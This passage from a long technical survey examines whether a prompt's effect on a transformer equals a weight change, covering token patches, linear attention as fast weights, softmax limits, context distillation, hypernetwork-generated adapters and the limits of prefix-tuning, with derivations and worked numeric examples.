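Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on a transformer with ten blocks, 32-entry vectors and eight attention heads per block. They had trained it to solve small regression problems from examples in the context, each with a hidden linear function of two random inputs. The context gave 100 input-output pairs, and the query was a new input whose output the model had to predict. Across 100 such problems, the patched model without the context agreed with the original model with the context to within about $10^{-6}$. An error of this size is consistent with rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

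Innocenti and Achour ran a similar check on a five-block model with 50 examples in the context. The two sides of their equation agreed closely in every block and at every position, at each of the several stages of training they checked. They also compared the directions of the patches. Within a block, the patches for different positions formed a pattern that looked similar from block to block, but the last token's patches in different blocks had no consistent relation to one another. The models were small and the comparisons were visual, so it is unclear whether language models would show the same patterns.

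Goldwaser and colleagues moved to real language models, giving Gemma 3 1B five short writing tasks, such as a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received the prompt and always chose its most probable next token. The patched model received only the latest token, and its weights were changed to account for the prompt and the text generated so far. When the two models chose different tokens, the researchers recorded a mismatch and continued both runs with the original model's token. The match rate therefore measures agreement one token at a time, without letting early errors build up.

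In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens. The disagreements came from the division in Gemma's scale vector. The researchers then used a more stable procedure. It changes the MLP's last matrix to bring the normalised output as close as possible to the target, which leaves only a small remainder for the scale vector. Dividing a small remainder by a small number introduces less error, and agreement in bfloat16 rose to 100%. Falcon-7B, which has no normalisation after the MLP, matched every token in bfloat16 without this procedure. The method also worked on the larger Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context.

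Spreading the patches over several blocks made the calculation more robust. Accuracy fell when the researchers patched only the last block, but patching the last few blocks was enough for good agreement.

These tests confirm that the formulas are correct and that computers can evaluate them accurately enough. They do not show that a set of weights can be used to predict a prompted model's answers. The researchers recompute the patches for every token, so an answer of 30 tokens needs 30 sets of weights. To produce each set, the original model has to process the whole context, and by then it has already determined the next token. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present their framework as a description of what a context does to each token, not as an efficient way to run a model. Building a reusable patch from many token patches is a separate problem.

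### The same equality in an untrained model

The derivation holds regardless of whether the model has been trained or what the context contains. If we replaced $W$ in the worked example with random numbers and recalculated $\Delta W$, the patched block would still match the original.

The equality holds for both trained and untrained models, which is a serious objection to using it to explain in-context learning. An explanation should show why a trained model improves when it is given examples and an untrained model does not. The equality also holds when the prompt fails. One prompt asked Gemma for a text without the letter "e". The original model did not follow the instruction, and the patched model still reproduced its output closely. Innocenti and Achour had difficulty getting good results on new regression problems from models with normalisation, but their equality still held in those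 models.

Dherin and colleagues concede that their equality holds for "any weight values (including initialization!)". They also say that no weights actually change while the model produces its answer. By "implicit" they mean the output is the same as if the weights had changed. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only the first generated token.

They reply that the equality gives them something to study. Every layer that can take a context as input produces some weight change, but some layers may produce more useful changes than others, and training may improve them. As evidence, they cite a comparison in which the patches settled as the context grew for attention but not for a recurrent network. They kept the two models similar in scale and trained the recurrent one for 10,000 steps.

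The reply is reasonable, since a formula that is true of every model can still help to compare models. But this particular difference has a simpler explanation. Attention takes a weighted average of the context's value vectors. If all tokens receive equal shares, adding a 101st token moves the average by only 1/101 of the difference between the new vector and the old average. The patch would then settle as the context grows even if the model had learned nothing. An untrained attention layer usually gives its tokens nearly equal shares, so measuring its patches on the same examples would show how much of the effect comes from training. If trained attention settled faster, or settled on patches that gave better predictions, that would be evidence about learning.

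The equality also does not show that the MLP is where the context's effect belongs. Dherin and colleagues contrast their result with the finding by Chen and colleagues that existing attention matrices cannot in general absorb a context exactly. They conclude that the MLP is a "natural reservoir" for changes that depend on the context. However, Chen and colleagues wanted one change for all queries, while the token patch has to work for only one. For a single query, attention can absorb the context just as easily. A query token on its own gives all its attention to itself, so its attention output is $W_O v$, where $v$ is its value vector with all heads joined together. The rank-one change

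$$\Delta W_O = \frac{\delta\, v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

adds the missing shift $\delta$ to that output, provided that $v$ is not zero and the block does not normalise attention's output before adding it to the running sum. The MLP then receives the correct input and needs no patch, and the running sum is correct without a change of bias.

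## One weight change for every query

A token patch is exact for one query and may be wrong for every other. If attention has no softmax, a single weight change computed from the context alone is exact for all queries, but no fixed matrix can reproduce the context's contribution once the softmax is included.

### The context as a matrix

Linear attention omits the softmax and multiplies each value vector directly by its score. For a token with query vector $q$, the output of one head is

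$$\sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q .$$

The two sides contain the same products in a different order. On the right, the layer first adds up the outer products of values and keys, then multiplies the resulting matrix by $q$. The context's share of this sum is

$$M_C = \sum_{j \in C} v_j k_j^{\top}.$$

Because of the mask, the context's keys and values do not depend on the query, so $M_C$ is the same for every query. For example, suppose the context has two tokens with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and values 3 and 5. Then $M_C$ is the row $(3,\ 5)$. The query vector $(1, 0)$ retrieves 3, $(0, 1)$ retrieves 5, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ retrieves 4.

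This also works in a deep model, by the same layer-by-layer argument as for the token patch. If we remove the context but add $M_C q$ to each head's output, using each layer's own $M_C$, every layer receives the same input as before. One matrix per head in each layer therefore replaces the context for every query, however long, and for every token of the answer. With GPT-3's dimensions, these matrices would hold about 151 million numbers, as many as the key-value cache holds for 64 tokens.

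### Finding a place for the matrix

A standard linear-attention layer has no weight matrix to which one could simply add $M_C$, so Chen and colleagues introduced a bias term, which is an extra matrix for each head. The layer adds this matrix to its sum of value-key products, and the conversion sets it to $M_C$.

Their argument that new key and value matrices cannot reproduce the context's effect compares the sums of value-key products for an input of zeros. It does not quite prove this for the layer's output, because an input of zeros also has a query vector of zero, so the output is zero with or without the context.

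A different comparison also shows that no single change to the attention weights works for every query. Suppose every vector is a single number, all the projections equal 1, and the context is one token with the value 1. A query $x$ produces $x \cdot x \cdot x = x^3$ without the context and $x^3 + x$ with it. Changing the attention weights can only turn $x^3$ into $c x^3$ for some number $c$. To match the output with the context, $c$ must be 2 when $x = 1$ and 1.25 when $x = 2$, so no value works for both. The same problem arises with larger vectors, because doubling the query multiplies the output without the context by eight but only doubles the context's contribution.

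Practical linear-attention models are slightly more complicated. Many apply a function $\phi$ to the keys and query vectors and divide by a normalising sum:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\, \phi(k_j)^{\top}\big)\, \phi(q)}{\big(\sum_j \phi(k_j)\big) \cdot \phi(q)} .$$

The context then adds a matrix to the numerator and a vector to the denominator, and the model has to store both. Chen and colleagues prove that the conversion remains exact if the model has a mask and encodes relative positions, and if the context contributes separately to the normalising sum. Relative positions matter because removing the context moves the query to an earlier position. The stored matrix compensates by treating the context tokens as if they came just before the start of the text.

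In tests on linear-attention models of five sizes, the converted model's scores differed from the prompted model's by less than five parts in a million. Chen and colleagues then trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters in which each of five trigger letters is always followed by the same randomly chosen letter. If "x" follows the trigger "a" once, it follows every later "a" in that sequence. The model predicted these letters with 99.95% accuracy with the context and 2.23% without it, which is close to chance for 52 upper- and lower-case letters. After conversion, it scored 99.95% without the context.

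Chen and colleagues write that one can freely combine the extra weights from several contexts. But in a deep model, the second context's keys and values depend on the first context. Their algorithm handles this dependence if the model processes the second context with the first context's matrices already in place. Adding matrices computed separately would generally give a different result.

### Why this does not contradict the token patch

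As noted earlier, the impossibility result concerns changes that work for all queries, while the token patch has to work for only one. An example from the paper by Dherin and colleagues shows how these two versions of the claim differ. They apply the token patch to linear attention, with a query token's attention to itself fixed at 1. A lone query then has the attention output $a = W_V x$, and the patch is

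$$\Delta_x W = W M_C\, \frac{q\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad q = W_Q x .$$

The matrix $M_C$ is the same for every query, but the factor after it changes. One might conclude that no single change to $W$ can work. However, if $W_V$ is invertible and the block has no skip connection, the fixed change

$$\Delta W = W M_C W_Q W_V^{-1}$$

is exact for every lone query. It first recovers $x$ from $a$, then computes what the context would have added. As in the earlier toy model with two weights, the smallest changes for separate queries differ even though a common one exists.

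Using the same weight change for every query depends on fixing the token's attention score with itself. With the usual score, $q \cdot k$, the token's output without context is again $x^3$ in the single-number example, and no fixed change to the next matrix can turn that into $x^3 + x$ for every $x$.

### Fast weights

The idea of a matrix that changes while a network processes its input is older than the transformer. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) described a system of two networks. Ordinary training sets the weights of the first network, which then changes the weights of the second as the input arrives. Researchers call the first network's weights slow and the second's fast.

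Schmidhuber (1991) tested the idea on a small task in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*. A simulated driver parks in one of three slots, does other things for a random length of time and then returns to the car. The system had to answer "Where is my car?", although the slot's signal appeared only briefly and random signals followed it. The fast network had one input, for the question, and three outputs, one for each slot. This network could hold the answer only in its three fast weights. After at most 6,000 time steps of training, the slow network had learned to strengthen the weight for the right slot.

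In this test the slow network set each fast weight separately, which takes a lot of computation in large networks. The same paper offers a less demanding rule that changes each fast weight by the product of two of the slow network's outputs, one for each end of the connection. The full change is then an outer product, like $v k^{\top}$ in linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this rule and linear attention are formally equivalent apart from normalisation. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are slow weights that produce the keys and values, and the running sum of the outer products of values and keys is a fast weight matrix. The mechanism claim is therefore a reasonable description of the computation itself in linear attention.

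The equivalence also works in the other direction. Gradient descent trains a linear layer by adding one outer product to its initial matrix for each training input, as described earlier. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) uses this to rewrite the trained layer as its initial matrix plus linear attention over every training input. Both forms give the same outputs but need different amounts of memory. For keys and values of length 128, the matrix takes as much space as 64 stored key-value pairs, however many pairs went into it.

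### Layers that learn while reading

Linear attention can add to its matrix but cannot correct it. Suppose a context first pairs the key $(1, 0)$ with the value 3 and later pairs the same key with 5. The matrix then returns 8. Schlag and colleagues replaced the simple addition with the delta rule,

$$M' = M + \beta\,(v - Mk)\,k^{\top},$$

which compares the new value with what the matrix currently returns for that key. With $\beta = 1$, the layer replaces 3 with 5, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it moves to 4. The model computes $\beta$ from the current token. The rule is the gradient step from the first section, with $k$ as the input, $v$ as the target and $\beta$ as the learning rate.

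Recent work extends this idea to larger memories and other losses. In *ParaTTT* (2026), the fast weights form a multilayer MLP. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step that makes this MLP better at producing the token's value vector from its key vector. Researchers call such methods test-time training because the training happens while the finished model is in use.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces its method with a transformer that has no attention layers and therefore no memory of earlier tokens. The method gives the model a memory by training its weights on the context's tokens as it processes them, using the same next-token loss as ordinary training. In this toy model, the context affects later predictions only through the changed weights.

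| Layer or model | What changes during reading | Change for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | one matrix per head | adds $v k^{\top}$ |
| Delta rule (Schlag and colleagues) | one matrix per head | adds $\beta (v - Mk) k^{\top}$ |
| *ParaTTT* | the weights of a small MLP | shrinks earlier changes, then takes a gradient step on the error in $v$ |
| Toy model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* | the model's MLP weights | takes a gradient step on the next-token loss |

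Another approach changes matrices that the transformer already has. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method called In-Place TTT, which writes rank-one updates into the last matrix of existing MLPs ($W_2$ above), so the prompt actually changes the weights temporarily.

The mechanism claim holds by design in all these layers. The training claim also holds for the layers that take gradient steps, but one has to specify which loss they reduce, because learning to produce value vectors from key vectors is a different task from predicting the next word, even though both use gradient descent. The weight change may also account for only part of the context's effect. In *GradLev* (2026), for instance, each prediction uses the preceding text and stored activations from it as well as the updated weights.

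One can replace the context in such a layer by saving the fast weights it produced and starting the query from them. Adding them permanently to the slow weights may give a different result. *ParaTTT* writes the weights as $W_0 + \Delta W$ and multiplies $\Delta W$ by a number between zero and one before each step. If that number is 0.9, about 35% of the context's change remains after ten further tokens, whereas the same change added to $W_0$ would not shrink.

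### Why the softmax breaks the equality

A lone query token attends only to itself, so its softmax attention output is $W_O W_V x$, which is linear in $x$ whatever the query and key matrices are. Adding even one context token makes the output nonlinear in $x$.

Let all the projections again equal 1 and let the context be one token with the value 1. The score of the context token is $x$, and the query's score for itself is $x^2$, so the output is

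$$a_C(x) = \frac{e^{x} + x\,e^{x^2}}{e^{x} + e^{x^2}} .$$

For $x = -1$, $0$ and $1$, this gives about $-0.76$, $0.5$ and $1$. Without the context, changed attention weights can produce only $cx$, which is zero at $x = 0$. Adding a bias would not help, because a straight line through the outer two points passes through 0.12 at $x = 0$, not 0.5. So no change to the attention weights can reproduce the effect of this one-token context for all queries, or even for these three.

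The reason is the exponential function. For single numbers, we can write the score's exponential as a series:

$$e^{qk} = 1 + qk + \frac{(qk)^2}{2} + \frac{(qk)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Each term is a function of the key times a function of the query, so we can sum it over the context in advance, as in linear attention. But there are infinitely many terms, so an exact conversion would need a matrix with infinitely many columns, and a finite matrix can only approximate the softmax.

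Chen and colleagues tried such an approximation on GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. They converted the context as if the model had linear attention, then added the result to the numerator and denominator of the original softmax attention. Without the context, the original model's scores differed from the prompted model's by 16.56%. The conversion reduced this difference by a little under half, to 9.17%.

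In one example, the context was the sentence "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington", and the query was "He is the CEO of". GPT-2 continued the query with "Microsoft" when it had the context and with the name of a cryptocurrency exchange when it didn't. After the conversion, it again produced "Microsoft". The contexts shown are single short sentences, so the examples provide little evidence of how well the method would preserve a long document.

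### What the MLP can repair

The MLP after attention can compute curved functions. In the example with single numbers, the MLP receives a multiple of $x$ when there is no context, so it could learn to compute approximately what the context would have produced. A single ReLU unit added to a straight line already fits all three points:

$$g(x) = 0.5 + 1.26x - 0.76\,\varphi(x).$$

The fit is worse between and beyond those points. At $x = -0.5$, the formula gives $-0.13$ instead of $-0.02$, and at $x = 2$ it gives 1.5 instead of 1.88. More units would reduce these errors over any limited range.

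They would not remove the errors entirely. A transformer with ReLU MLPs and no normalisation, whatever its depth and width, computes a piecewise linear function of a lone token's vector, because attention over a single token is linear and the MLPs are piecewise linear. With the context present, the softmax generally makes the function curved, and a piecewise linear function cannot match a curve exactly. This is a stronger argument against the exact all-queries claim than the fact that token patches vary, but it covers only this kind of transformer. Smooth MLPs and normalisation also produce curves, so whether an exact match is possible in models with either of them needs a separate argument.

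In a real model, a one-token query must be an entry in the embedding table, not an arbitrary vector, and GPT-3's table has only roughly 50,000 entries. The last MLP matrix alone has enough free parameters to match nearly that many queries, so one-token queries might not expose the failure. There are far more possible longer queries, and they cause a different problem.

Suppose the query has two tokens, again with all projections equal to 1 and a skip connection around attention. Two different queries can leave exactly the same running sum at the last token:

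| Query tokens | Running sum without the context | Running sum with the context |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ and $0$ | $-1$ | $-0.33$ |
| $-0.5$ and $-0.5$ | $-1$ | $-0.71$ |

Without the context, the MLP receives $-1$ for both queries, so it must return the same output for both. With the context, the running sums differ, so the block's outputs will usually differ too. When they do, no single change to the MLP can reproduce both outputs without the context, however large the MLP is, because attention has already removed the information that distinguishes the two queries.

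Changing the attention weights as well would separate these queries, but others would then coincide, because the block has to compress two token vectors into one. In a deep model, later attention layers can attend to the first query token again, so a collision in one block does not prove that the whole model fails. Such collisions still make the all-queries claim harder to satisfy for longer queries, so testing a static patch only on short ones may overstate how well it works.

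### How much a fixed change can hold

An approximate match may be good enough in practice. There is, however, a limit that applies to approximate matches as well. Suppose the context lists $n$ random bits, the query may ask for any one of them, and the prompted model always answers correctly. Two lists that differ in bit 17 require different answers to a question about bit 17, so they require different effective weights. There are $2^n$ possible lists. If the weight change consists of $P$ numbers with $b$ bits each, it can take at most $2^{bP}$ forms, and therefore

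$$n \le bP .$$

If we accept a 90% chance of a correct answer for each bit, the change still needs at least $0.53n$ bits. A weight change of fixed size must therefore fail for long enough contexts. The argument assumes limited precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could store any list. Real weights usually have 16 or 32 bits.

This limit is consistent with the exact conversion of linear attention. A linear-attention model also keeps the context in matrices of fixed size, so beyond the limit the prompted model can no longer answer every question correctly, and the converted model makes the same mistakes. With softmax attention, the key-value cache grows with every token, as Irie and Gershman (2025) emphasise in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. The prompted model can then have access to more information than any fixed weight change could hold.

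The limit is high in real models. Chen and colleagues' 12-layer model has vectors of length 128. With one full-width head per layer, its extra matrices contain 196,608 numbers, or about 6.3 million bits at 32-bit precision. Their test with five trigger letters requires only about 29 bits, so the perfect conversion there does not test capacity.

For GPT-3, a full context of 2,048 tokens contains at most about 32,000 bits, because each token is one of roughly 50,000. Two thousand 16-bit numbers could hold that much, so changing a single bias vector of length 12,288 would provide enough space. All 175 billion weights could store contexts of up to about 180 billion tokens. The counting argument therefore rules out only very small weight changes for contexts that GPT-3 can read, but it rules out larger changes when contexts are longer. For example, a rank-one change to one MLP matrix of GPT-3's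 size holds about 980,000 bits, which is not enough for an arbitrary text of more than about 63,000 tokens.

A model can have enough space to store values and still fail to retrieve them correctly. Schlag and colleagues point out that a key-value matrix returns stored values without interference only if their keys are at right angles to one another, and at most $d$ keys with $d$ entries can be. If we add a third pair to the earlier two, with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value 2, the matrix becomes $(4.2,\ 6.6)$, and the three keys retrieve 4.2, 6.6 and 7.8 instead of 3, 5 and 2. The delta rule cannot solve this either, because any matrix that returns 3 and 5 for the first two keys must return 5.8 for the third.

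Softmax attention can keep the three pairs apart. If we multiply the scores by 20 before applying the softmax, the three keys retrieve about 3.00, 4.95 and 2.05. A larger multiplier would bring the results closer to the stored values, because the exponential would give nearly all the attention to the best match. In a head of GPT-3's size, with keys of length 128, a linear key-value matrix could hold at most 128 pairs without interference, while a full context has 2,048 tokens.

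## Replacing a prompt by a weight change, and the reverse

With softmax attention, a fixed weight change can usually only approximate the effect of a context, but the approximation may be good enough to use. One can test this by computing a weight change from a sample of queries, removing the context, and comparing the patched model with the prompted one on queries outside the sample.

### Fitting one patch to many queries

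Dherin and colleagues combine many token patches into one static patch. For sample query number $i$, let $a_i$ be the attention output without the context and $\delta_i$ the shift that the context causes. The first MLP matrix $W$ turns this shift into the correction $t_i = W\delta_i$, which the token patch for that query reproduces exactly. A static patch $M$ should come as close as possible for all $n$ queries at once, so they choose the $M$ that minimises

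$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert M a_i - t_i \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$M Z = \sum_{i} t_i a_i^{\top}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i} a_i a_i^{\top},$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $Z$, if it has one, gives $M$. Mazzawi and colleagues prove that the solution is unique exactly when $Z$ is invertible, which requires the vectors $a_i$ to span the whole space. If they do not, infinitely many matrices fit equally well. One can then add a penalty on large entries of $M$, which singles out one solution. If the block also needs a change of bias, the best single vector is the average of the shifts $\delta_i$.

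In the earlier worked example, two queries had attention outputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and both needed the correction $(1, -2)$. Least squares returns the matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, which is exact for both. If we add a third query with attention output $(1, 0)$ that needs the correction $(0, -2)$, no matrix is exact for all three. The third output is the average of the other two, so any matrix that is exact for them gives it the correction $(1, -2)$. Least squares then changes the first row to $(0.67, 0)$, so the first entry of the correction is 0.67 for all three queries, when it should be 1, 1 and 0.

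The fit to the first two queries was perfect only because there were two of them and the vectors had two entries. A single matrix can produce any required corrections for as many linearly independent queries as its input has entries, so only queries outside the sample can test the claim about all queries.

Dherin and colleagues ran such a test on a one-block transformer trained on small regression problems. For a fixed context, they computed the patch from between 1 and 100 sample queries and tried it on 100 new ones. With few sample queries, the patch did noticeably better on the sample than on the new queries. As the sample grew, the gap narrowed and the patched model's outputs approached those of the prompted model on both sets. This is a favourable case, because each query contained only two numbers and the correct answer was a linear function of them, while questions put to a language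 model vary in many more ways.

### Instructions and dictionaries in Gemma

Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method to every layer of Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model on each sample text with and without the instruction, including the answer both times. They then fitted a patch to the shifts in each layer, from the bottom up, as with token patches. Gemma has no bias to absorb the average shift, so the last MLP matrix does so instead.

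They used ten sample texts for arithmetic, translation and detoxification (rewriting an offensive sentence politely), and five for naming capitals. These short texts probably supply only a few hundred vectors, and each of Gemma's vectors has more than a thousand entries. Many different patches would fit such a small sample, so the results on new queries matter most.

| Task | Measure | With the prompt | Patched, no prompt |
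|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplying three digits | correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | similarity of meaning | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | similarity of meaning | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Capital of a country | correct answers | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Detoxification | toxicity (lower is better) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Detoxification | similarity to a reference text | 68.1% | 62.2% |

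In the arithmetic tests, the query "3, 4, 7" has to give 14 with one patch and 84 with the other. The patched model got every answer right in each of five runs, but each run used only 20 test examples and took its score from the best of ten fitting steps. A patch that is right 86% of the time would get all 20 right in about 5% of runs, and choosing the best step makes a lucky score more likely. The true accuracy is probably high but may be somewhat below 100%.

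The translation scores that Mazzawi and colleagues list as accuracy are ratings from BERT, an older language model, of how similar two words are in meaning. A wrong word with a related meaning therefore earns partial credit. In the capital-naming task, only the exact city counts as correct, and the patch lost two fifths of the prompted model's accuracy. The stricter scoring and the smaller sample may each explain part of this loss. In detoxification, the patched model removed as much toxicity as the prompted one but kept less of the original meaning.

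These instructions rely on abilities the model already has. The made-up dictionaries are a harder test because the patch must supply the information. The sample questions used three wordings, such as the dictionary's name and a key followed by "equals". Mazzawi and colleagues then tested three other wordings, such as asking what value corresponds to the key.

| Dictionary entries | Same wordings | New wordings |
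|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The middle column is closer to a score on the sample than to a test on new queries, so the last column is better evidence about the all-queries claim. Guessing among 32 values would be right about 3% of the time, so the patch has stored many of the entries, but whether the model can retrieve them depends on how the query is worded. Mazzawi and colleagues do not report how the prompted model handles the new wordings, though it would probably do well because the dictionary is in its prompt.

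Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and suggest a better-tuned penalty on large entries. More varied sample questions might also help. Lack of space is not the cause, since 32 one-word values amount to only several hundred bits.

### Training a model to imitate its prompted self

A static patch matches a model's internal activations. One can also train the weights to match its outputs, which is the approach that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called context distillation. The original model with the context serves as the teacher, and a copy without the context serves as the student. Training changes the student's weights $\theta'$ to reduce

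$$L(\theta') = \sum_x D\big(f_\theta(C, x)\,\big\Vert\, f_{\theta'}(x)\big), \qquad D(p\,\Vert\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are equal. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the all-queries equation holds for every query used in training.

Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt, as Askell and colleagues explain, makes the model more likely to write text that resembles the prompt, whereas a prompted model predicts how a text continues after the prompt. If the context is "Answer every question in French", fine-tuning on that sentence mainly makes the sentence more probable. Distillation avoids this and also reduces the risk of overfitting to one short text. However, its advantage over fine-tuning became much smaller when Askell and colleagues gave both models an additional small prompt.

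The student learns from the teacher's answers, which already reflect the teacher's processing of the context. Successful distillation therefore supports the all-queries claim but not the training claim, which concerns training on the context itself.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) generalised the method by letting the student receive a different version of the input and learn only a selected part of the teacher's output. For example, the student can learn to give the teacher's final answer without the reasoning that led to it. The equation then has to apply only to the selected part.

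A student that learns only from the teacher's texts also never practises continuing a long answer after one of its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write complete answers without the context and compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each step. It also reverses the order of the two distributions in $D$, which penalises the student most for words that the teacher would be very unlikely to use. Each unfinished answer is another query in the earlier sense, so the student trains on the queries it will actually meet.

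### Networks that produce adapters

Distillation needs a new training run for each context. Training one network to predict the result for any context avoids this. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) applied a similar idea to activations, training a language model to compress instructions into a few special tokens whose activations then stand in for the instruction. Newer systems instead use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to turn a document into a LoRA adapter, which is a low-rank change to the model's weights.

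*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes such a system, CLIK. A frozen language model processes the document. The hypernetwork takes a weighted mix of the activations from all the model's layers and generates the whole adapter in one pass. The same frozen model, with the adapter attached, then answers questions without the document. During training, the teacher is again the same model with the document in its prompt, and only the hypernetwork's weights change. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn and colleagues, 2026) also trains with context distillation but generates each layer's adapter independently.

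*SHINE* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) appends trainable memory tokens to the document and uses their activations as the hypernetwork's input. In the first of two training stages, the tasks include reconstructing the document from the adapter. In the second, the model answers questions about documents. SHINE's stated goal is for the adapted model to answer accurately and naturally, which differs from imitating the prompted model. If the prompted model misreads a passage, an adapter that gives the right answer meets this goal but violates the all-queries equation. Comparing accuracies can hide such differences, so a test of the equation should also count how often the two models give the same answer.

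The size of the adapter limits how much it can store, as the earlier counting argument showed. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that divides a long context into chunks, generates a block of the adapter for each, and joins the blocks, so the adapter's rank grows with the number of chunks. The adapter can therefore store more, but it saves less memory. Part of the adapter does not depend on the context.

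Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, compared adapters generated by two hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, with adapters that they fine-tuned directly, either on next-token prediction or on questions and answers. The hypernetworks' adapters concentrated their effect in fewer directions than the fine-tuned ones. They also pointed in similar directions for different documents, whereas the fine-tuned adapters were almost at right angles to one another.

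This is another sign that different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. It also weakens any argument that uses the success of hypernetworks to support the training claim, because their adapters look unlike the results of ordinary training. The adapters for different documents may be similar because each one has to make the model answer as if a document were present, in addition to storing what the document contains.

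Yang and colleagues also tried combining the adapters for several documents. Combining the hypernetwork's intermediate vectors and generating a new adapter from the result worked better than merging the finished adapters. Weight changes for separate documents therefore do not combine as simply as they would if each held only its own document's facts.

Other hypernetworks produce adapters from code repositories or from descriptions of skills for AI agents, according to *vSFT* (2026). *vSFT* uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

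### What a prompt can change in attention

The reverse question is whether some prompt has the same effect as a given change of weights. Researchers usually study this with inputs that are more flexible than text. A soft prompt replaces the embeddings of the prompt's tokens with trainable vectors, which need not match any real word. Prefix-tuning places trainable vectors before the query in every layer. Any ordinary prompt corresponds to a soft prompt, and any soft prompt to a prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix of the same length can't.

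Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, identified a limit on what a prefix can do in one attention layer. Suppose token $i$ of the query gives share $\alpha_{ij}$ of its attention to token $j$ when there is no prefix. Now add one prefix token, which takes a share $\beta_i$. The scores between the query's own tokens stay the same, so the softmax reduces all their shares by the same factor:

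$$\alpha'_{ij} = (1 - \beta_i)\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad a'_i = (1 - \beta_i)\,a_i + \beta_i v_0 ,$$

where $v_0$ is the prefix token's contribution to the output. The fourth token in the first section's softmax example had this effect on the other three. A prefix can therefore pull the output towards a fixed vector (or, if it has several tokens, towards a mixture of several vectors), but it cannot change which query tokens receive more attention than others. A change to the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can.

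The result holds exactly for the first layer. From the second layer on, the query's vectors already contain the effect of the prefix, so the ratios can change. For two attention layers with nothing between them, Petrov and colleagues show that the prefix adds terms to the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, but each new term involves the original vector of at most one of the two tokens. Changing the weights can also change how the two vectors interact.

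They first trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix of one token reached 0%. They then trained a model with four heads on an equal mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. The examples gave no sign of which task was meant, and without a prefix the model chose more or less at random. Training a prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

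A deeper model trained on the same mixture could also combine its abilities. With a suitable prefix, it reached 93% accuracy at sorting the digits and adding one to each, a combination it had never done in training. It reached only 1% on a counting task, which replaces each digit with the number of times that digit occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). A four-layer model learned this counting task with 92% accuracy through a rank-one LoRA change to its MLPs, but scored 0% with a prefix that had the same number of trainable entries.

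These results suggest that prompts mainly select and combine abilities that training has already produced. A successful prefix for the counting task may still exist, because training may have failed to find it. The models were also very small, and a large language model has many more abilities to combine.

A simple probability example gives a firmer limit. Suppose a model has learned to predict coin flips, and each coin in its training had a chance of heads chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal prediction for heads is $(h + 1)/(h + t + 2)$. Suppose we now want the model to predict flips of a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. After ten heads in a row, the chance is almost certainly 0.8, so the right prediction is 0.8, but the model predicts 11/12, or about 0.92.

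A prompt made of flips can only add to $h$ and $t$. A long prompt with 80% heads would keep the prediction near 0.8, but for the other coin too. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts improved a trained network's predictions in this kind of task but did not make them optimal, and that changing the weights gave more flexibility.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves another limit for a one-layer transformer with fixed weights. It constructs two examples that share a token and shows that, under certain assumptions about the weights, no soft prompt makes the model give the correct last output for both.

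A full ordinary prompt for GPT-3 holds about 32,000 bits, far fewer than the 280 million bits in the rank-four LoRA file described earlier, so there are far more possible adapters than prompts. Unless nearly all such adapters have the same effect, most of them have no equivalent prompt of that length. A soft prompt of 2,048 tokens contains about 25 million numbers, so this counting argument does not rule out equivalent soft prompts.

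### Prompts as lookup tables

Other results seem to contradict these limits. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, their construction uses a number of layers proportional to the sequence's length.

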